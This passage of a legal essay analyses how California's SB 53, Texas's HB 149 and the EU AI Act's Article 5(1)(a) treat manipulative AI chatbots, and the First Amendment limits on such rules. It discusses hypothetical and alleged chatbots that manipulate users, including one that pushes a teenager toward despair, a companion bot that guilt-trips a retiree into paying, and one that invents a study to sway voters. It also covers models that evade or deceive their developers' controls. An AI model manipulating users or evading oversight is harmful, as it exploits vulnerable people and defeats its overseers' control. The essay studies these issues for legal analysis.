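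The families have a better answer when a feature can cause harm whatever the chatbot says. An app that keeps a teenager awake until four every morning damages his health even if it talks only about football. Courts have been somewhat willing to let states regulate on that basis. In August, Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block California's limits on personalised social media feeds for minors, which TikTok, Meta and YouTube had challenged on free speech grounds. California had cited research on lost sleep, depression and self-harm. The ruling is preliminary, and it concerns feeds, which arrange other people's posts, whereas a chatbot holds a user's attention mainly through its own replies.

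Whether a case is about an app's words or its design also affects what a family has to prove. In some product cases the manufacturer is strictly liable, so the injured person does not have to prove fault. If a court called an app's sentences a defective product, a family could win damages for speech with less proof than is required under the First Amendment even for a damaging lie. Requiring negligence would reduce this problem, because the family would have to show that a careful company would have added an age check or a better response to a crisis.

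One way to test whether a design claim is really about design is to ask whether the company could fix the alleged defect without removing any idea or opinion from the conversations. If it could, a court can treat the claim much like one about Lyft's app. Age checks, session limits and parental controls pass this test. A system that brings in a trained person when a user describes a suicide plan probably passes too, although it has to read the user's messages first. A demand that the chatbot stop agreeing with hopeless users does not pass, so the state or the family would have to justify it as a restriction on speech, perhaps along the lines of *Carter*.

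This test would leave out the kind of persuasion alleged in the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father, Charbel, is among those suing OpenAI. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, he says ChatGPT led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. He counted 32 uses of "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, in three sessions. A time limit or an age check might have kept Mathias from those conversations, but his father describes him as persuaded by an idea that philosophers have argued about for more than two thousand years.

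## Manipulation in AI statutes: California, Texas and the European Union

Families who sue over a chatbot's words mostly rely on old laws about defective products, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Legislatures have also written rules specifically for AI, a few of which cover manipulation. California's main AI safety law covers certain criminal conduct by models, a Texas law covers AI meant to encourage certain acts, and the European Union has banned some manipulative techniques.

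### California: crimes committed by a model

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The framework must include the thresholds that the company has chosen for deciding whether a model could pose such a risk.

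The definition of catastrophic risk, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it, begins with the size of the harm. The model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
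- evading the control of its developer or user
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, "including theft by false pretense", if a human had done it

The definition covers harmful speech mainly through extortion, which means getting property by threats, and theft by false pretense, which means getting it by lying. An AI agent could do either using only text messages. California therefore did not have to define manipulation to cover such messages, because it relied on kinds of speech that states may already punish.

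Comparing the model to a human also avoids having to decide whether software can commit a crime, but it doesn't completely solve the problem of mental state. A person commits theft by false pretense only if he knows that his statement is false and means to cheat someone. Suppose an agent reads a company's accounts, sees that it is bankrupt and tells investors that it is thriving. A human who did that would be committing theft. If the agent instead invents a healthy balance sheet, the way models invent citations, it's much harder to say what the imaginary human would have known.

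The human oversight condition excludes most current AI fraud. The man who used a chatbot to sell shares in an invented lithium mine was directing it, so ordinary fraud law applies to him but this part of SB 53 probably does not. A group of AI agents that started an investment scam on their own could fall within the definition if the losses passed $1 billion, but it isn't clear whether a million separate losses of just over $1,000 would count as a single incident.

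SB 53 excludes risks from information a model outputs if people can find that information in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A California Legislature analysis lists this exclusion among the amendments to the bill. Another amendment folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, so the final law depends less on what a model can do and more on the harm that might follow.

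Mass political persuasion falls outside the definition because changing a voter's mind causes no loss of property and is not a crime. If a chatbot persuaded voters with facts from newspapers, the exclusion for public information would probably apply as well. SB 53 mentions "deceptive techniques" only in its list of incidents that developers must report to the state. That item is limited to a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, so a developer would not have to report under it that a model had deceived voters, even millions of them.

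### Texas: acts that AI encourages

An early Texas bill by Representative Giovanni Capriglione, *H.B. No. 1709*, would have prohibited AI that used "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, in almost the same words as the EU AI Act. The introduced version of his next bill, *H.B. No. 149*, replaced this with a single sentence prohibiting AI that intentionally uses deceptive trade practices, as Texas consumer law defines them. The legislature later removed that sentence.

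The enacted version of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* still has a section called "Manipulation of Human Behavior", but it covers much less than the title suggests. The section prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

Because the Texas law lists outcomes, a court does not have to decide whether a message bypassed someone's reason. A developer who builds a system to argue for suicide breaks the law whether its arguments are honest or manipulative. The law does not cover attempts to influence people's savings, votes or vaccination decisions.

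The word "encourage" makes the law vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. It covers more than incitement, which requires imminent lawless action, and Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging suicide in the *Melchert-Dinkel* case. Texas could cite *United States v. Hansen* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court saved a federal law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading "encourages" to mean criminal solicitation or aiding a crime. The same reading could save the Texas rule on criminal activity, but it fits the rule on self-harm poorly because there may be no crime to solicit. The phrase "harm another person" is also vague. It is unclear whether it applies to an app that helps patients write damaging reviews of a dentist.

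HB 149 also bars any interpretation that would impose a requirement adversely affecting the right of free speech. A judge could rely on this clause to read "encourage" narrowly. But developers can't determine from it which conversations are safe, and a legislature cannot make an unconstitutional rule valid by declaring that the rule respects the Constitution.

The intent requirement will probably exclude most of the cases that worry parents. Even if the companion app in the earlier example had encouraged self-harm, its managers could say they were aiming only at revenue. That answer might fail under the recklessness standard in *Counterman*, but HB 149 requires the developer or deployer to aim at the result.

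### The European Union: techniques that cause significant harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies to manipulation on any subject. It bans selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques if two conditions are met. First, the techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Second, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

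*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how regulators should read these terms. It describes manipulative techniques as ones designed, or objectively aiming, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. Persuasion is lawful if the system is open about its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. By this standard, the chatbot that played on the widow's fears and hid its commission manipulated her, even though it told no lies. The guidelines note that, under European consumer law, even accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a distorting way.

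In the Commission's view, the ban can apply even if no one intended the manipulation. A model might learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human reviewers who rated them highly. In the Commission's example, a provider builds a well-being chatbot to promote healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous exercise. The Commission considers the ban to apply if the chatbot is capable of this and the provider has not taken appropriate steps to prevent the harm.

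This is about as close as any of the three laws comes to a capability threshold for manipulation, though it has no numerical cutoff and a provider can avoid the ban by adding safeguards. A company could argue that "purposefully" must refer to somebody's purpose, but the Commission answers that an AI system can have implicit objectives of its own. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

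Under the guidelines, regulators normally examine the reasoning of the average member of the group that a system targets. If the system tailors its manipulation so closely to each user that the average is not informative, they may examine the individual user's reasoning instead. American courts would find this harder because they would first have to explain why the state may judge how an argument affects anyone's reasoning.

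Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects build up. The effect on each individual must still be significant, so a trivial loss does not qualify even if millions of people suffer it.

That condition makes Article 5(1)(a) weak against political persuasion. Suppose the chatbot that invented a study of rent control had been advising European voters. The guidelines allow occasional made-up facts if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, but they are stricter about sensitive contexts such as elections. The invented study might therefore count as a deceptive technique, but a vote cast for a bad reason is not one of the listed harms. The Commission mentions damage to society only as something that can compound harm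 to individuals. The European Union regulates political campaigns more directly through a separate law on political advertising, which requires explicit consent before a campaign uses someone's personal data to target them online. That law would also raise problems under *Sorrell* if an American state copied it.

The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement has been slow to start. The European Commission reported in 2026 that the rules for enforcing the ban would apply only from 2 August 2026, and that countries were still choosing the authorities responsible. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, seven months after the deadline. No authority appears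 to have fined a company under Article 5(1)(a) yet.

In 2026, lawmakers postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the August changes went ahead. Since then, chatbots have also had to tell users they are talking to AI. The Commission hopes this will reduce manipulation, though the earlier experiments give little reason to expect much from AI labels.

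### A companion bot that uses guilt

Suppose a retired bus driver who lives alone pays $30 a month for a companion bot. When he says he can't really afford it, the bot replies that it has nobody else and had thought he was different from the people who left. He feels ashamed and keeps paying for two more years, which costs him $720. The company never told the bot to make him feel guilty, but it rewarded the model for keeping subscribers, and this reinforced replies that used guilt.

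| | California's SB 53 | Texas's HB 149 | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the bot's messages? | Probably not, since guilt is neither a threat nor a clear lie | No, because paying for an app is not self-harm, harm to others or a crime | Probably, as a manipulative technique |
| Must the company have intended them? | The test is whether a human who acted this way would have committed a crime | Yes | No |
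| Is the harm large enough? | No, since even a million such users would lose only $720 million | The law sets no minimum | Not from the money alone, but possibly if his health suffers |
| What happens if the law applies? | The company's published framework must address the risk | A civil penalty, if the company does not fix the problem within 60 days | A ban and a possible fine |

The result under SB 53 would be the same even if the bot threatened to send his private messages to his daughter unless he kept paying. A human who did that could be guilty of extortion, but one man's loss is nowhere near $1 billion. A company that built its bot on a smaller model also might not be a frontier developer.

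Texas's law would become relevant if the bot told him that he might as well die if he left. The attorney general would have to show that the company intentionally aimed to encourage him to kill himself, and the company would answer that it was only trying to reduce cancellations.

The European case depends on whether the driver is harmed in other ways besides losing money. One of the Commission's examples of psychological harm is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, with suicidal behaviour as a possible result. The Commission's guidelines allow a companion bot that is engaging but unlikely to cause an unhealthy attachment. If the driver has lost only $30 a month, he is probably closer to the lawful example. If the bot has also persuaded him to give up his weekly card game, and he has become depressed and stopped seeing anyone, regulators have a much better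 case.

His loneliness would not bring him under Article 5(1)(b), a related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness is not specific enough because anyone may experience it. His age might count if the bot was exploiting some decline that came with it.

Ordinary consumer law may help him more than any of these AI rules. The European directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits aggressive selling and does not require significant harm. Texas still has its law on deceptive trade practices, even though the legislature decided not to mention it in HB 149. A claim under that law would be easier if the bot had told him something false about his account, such as that he would owe a fee for cancelling.

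### Publishing a safety plan

Whether a law is constitutional under the First Amendment also depends on what it requires a company to do. A law that would be unconstitutional if it banned release might be upheld if it required only a report.

Requiring a report is still compelled speech, which the First Amendment limits because people have a right not to speak. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might have to pay court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that possibility. In commercial dealings, a state may generally require the disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. This test is much easier for a state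 to meet than strict scrutiny.

California's AB 2013, the training data law, has become an early test of how far that exception extends to AI. Since January 2026 developers have had to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including the size of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material. xAI sued just before the law took effect. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), xAI claims that the law violates the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

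On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had to show it was likely to win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California answered in July that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between models. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief filed a week later, which argued that large technology companies control information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can loosen that control.

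A safety framework is harder to defend as purely factual than a summary of training data. The number of documents in a dataset is a fact, but a company that explains which risks it considers catastrophic is partly giving an opinion. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but not one requiring them to report their emissions. That difference may be relevant to SB 53, whose frameworks are more like the risk reports.

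California's best answer is that SB 53 lets a company set its own thresholds and explain them in its own words, rather than making it adopt the state's view. The state can punish the company for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not for reasonable statements made in good faith.

Adding manipulation to the required frameworks would make them harder to defend under the First Amendment. A company can describe how it tests for cyberattacks without saying much about politics, but to explain how it tests for manipulation, it might have to say when an appeal to fear about immigration becomes improper. Such a disclosure would be close to the reports on hate speech and misinformation that the Ninth Circuit subjected to strict scrutiny in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Requiring companies to disclose only the method and results of a named test would reduce the problem.

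### Testing and safeguards

A duty to add safeguards goes further, because it can change what a model says. A Colorado law that xAI challenged in April 2026 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI discrimination.

According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the law compelled speech, burdened users' speech and favoured one viewpoint. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks after xAI sued but based its argument on equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

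The court did not have to decide the speech claims at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked for a pause because legislators might change the law. Legislators changed it in May. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a replacement bill that drops mandatory bias audits and disclosures and takes effect in January 2027. The suit achieved much of what xAI wanted but produced no ruling to guide other states.

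States that write AI laws now have to expect federal opposition too. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) connects the Justice Department's intervention to a December 2025 executive order, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and to the administration's March 2026 framework for federal legislation.

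A duty of care against manipulation would be harder to defend than Colorado's law was. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whether a person or a model is responsible, so Colorado could argue that its safeguards prevented a separate wrong. But making the bus driver feel guilty is not illegal in itself, so a state that required companies to stop their bots from using guilt would have to justify restricting what the bots say.

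Courts have been more receptive to some safeguards that do not restrict what is said. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit issued a split decision on California's design code for children's online services. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the decision narrowed the law but revived some of its design requirements, including age estimation and protective default privacy settings. In 2025 the same court had left in force parts of a California law on addictive social media, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025).

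In the bus driver's case, a state could require a cancel button that works without another conversation with the bot. The bot could still say it would miss him, but he could leave before reading that, and no official would have to decide whether the message was manipulative.

### Liability after a violation

Liability applies later than a safeguard, after a message has been sent, and it can restrict less speech. A court considers particular messages and leaves the speaker free to send others, as in the cases on fraud, threats and suicide.

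Texas's HB 149 is unusually mild. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so families cannot sue under it. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix the problem before suing. If the company doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. The state cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

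Texas also bars courts from holding a company liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, which removes much of the incentive to avoid testing. But the enacted wording is too broad because it requires only that the company discover the violation, whereas the introduced bill protected a company that "discovers and cures" one. Read literally, the law would protect managers who did nothing after finding that their bot encouraged suicide, although a court might avoid that result by reading the clause together with the 60-day opportunity to fix violations.

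Under HB 149, a company is also not liable when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, which suits a product with many lawful uses. If a stalker used a general-purpose chatbot to push his former partner towards self-harm, the state would have to pursue him and not the developer.

### A bar on release

A ban on releasing a model is the hardest consequence to defend, because a court may treat it as a prior restraint, as the panel in *Bernstein* treated the licensing of encryption software. The Supreme Court has been especially suspicious of such restrictions since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which it reversed an order shutting down a newspaper for printing scandalous accusations. In 1971 the government said that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, would harm national security. The Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing them,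 though officials could still prosecute a crime afterwards.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a model is a product. The government approves new drugs and aircraft before companies may sell them, and few people call that censorship. This comparison is reasonable when the danger is that an agent will break into a hospital's network, but weaker when the danger is that people will find the model convincing, because the supposed defect is then the effect of its words. The comparison is much stronger if Salib is right that a model's output is not protected speech.

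The Court does allow some licensing of speech. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices held that such a board must decide quickly, go to court if it wants to ban a film, and prove there that the film is unprotected, and that the court must rule promptly.

An agency that licensed models would struggle to meet these conditions in the case of manipulation. Google DeepMind's experiments did not separate manipulation from honest persuasion, and even a perfect measurement of manipulation would not prove that a model's speech was unprotected. The agency could more easily prove that an AI agent had broken into a test network.

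Congress would face the same problem if it gave a federal agency power over model releases, as the MONITOR Act would. If the agency treated persuasive power as a danger, a developer could compare the agency to Maryland's censors and demand that it prove promptly in court which of the model's future conversations the First Amendment does not protect.
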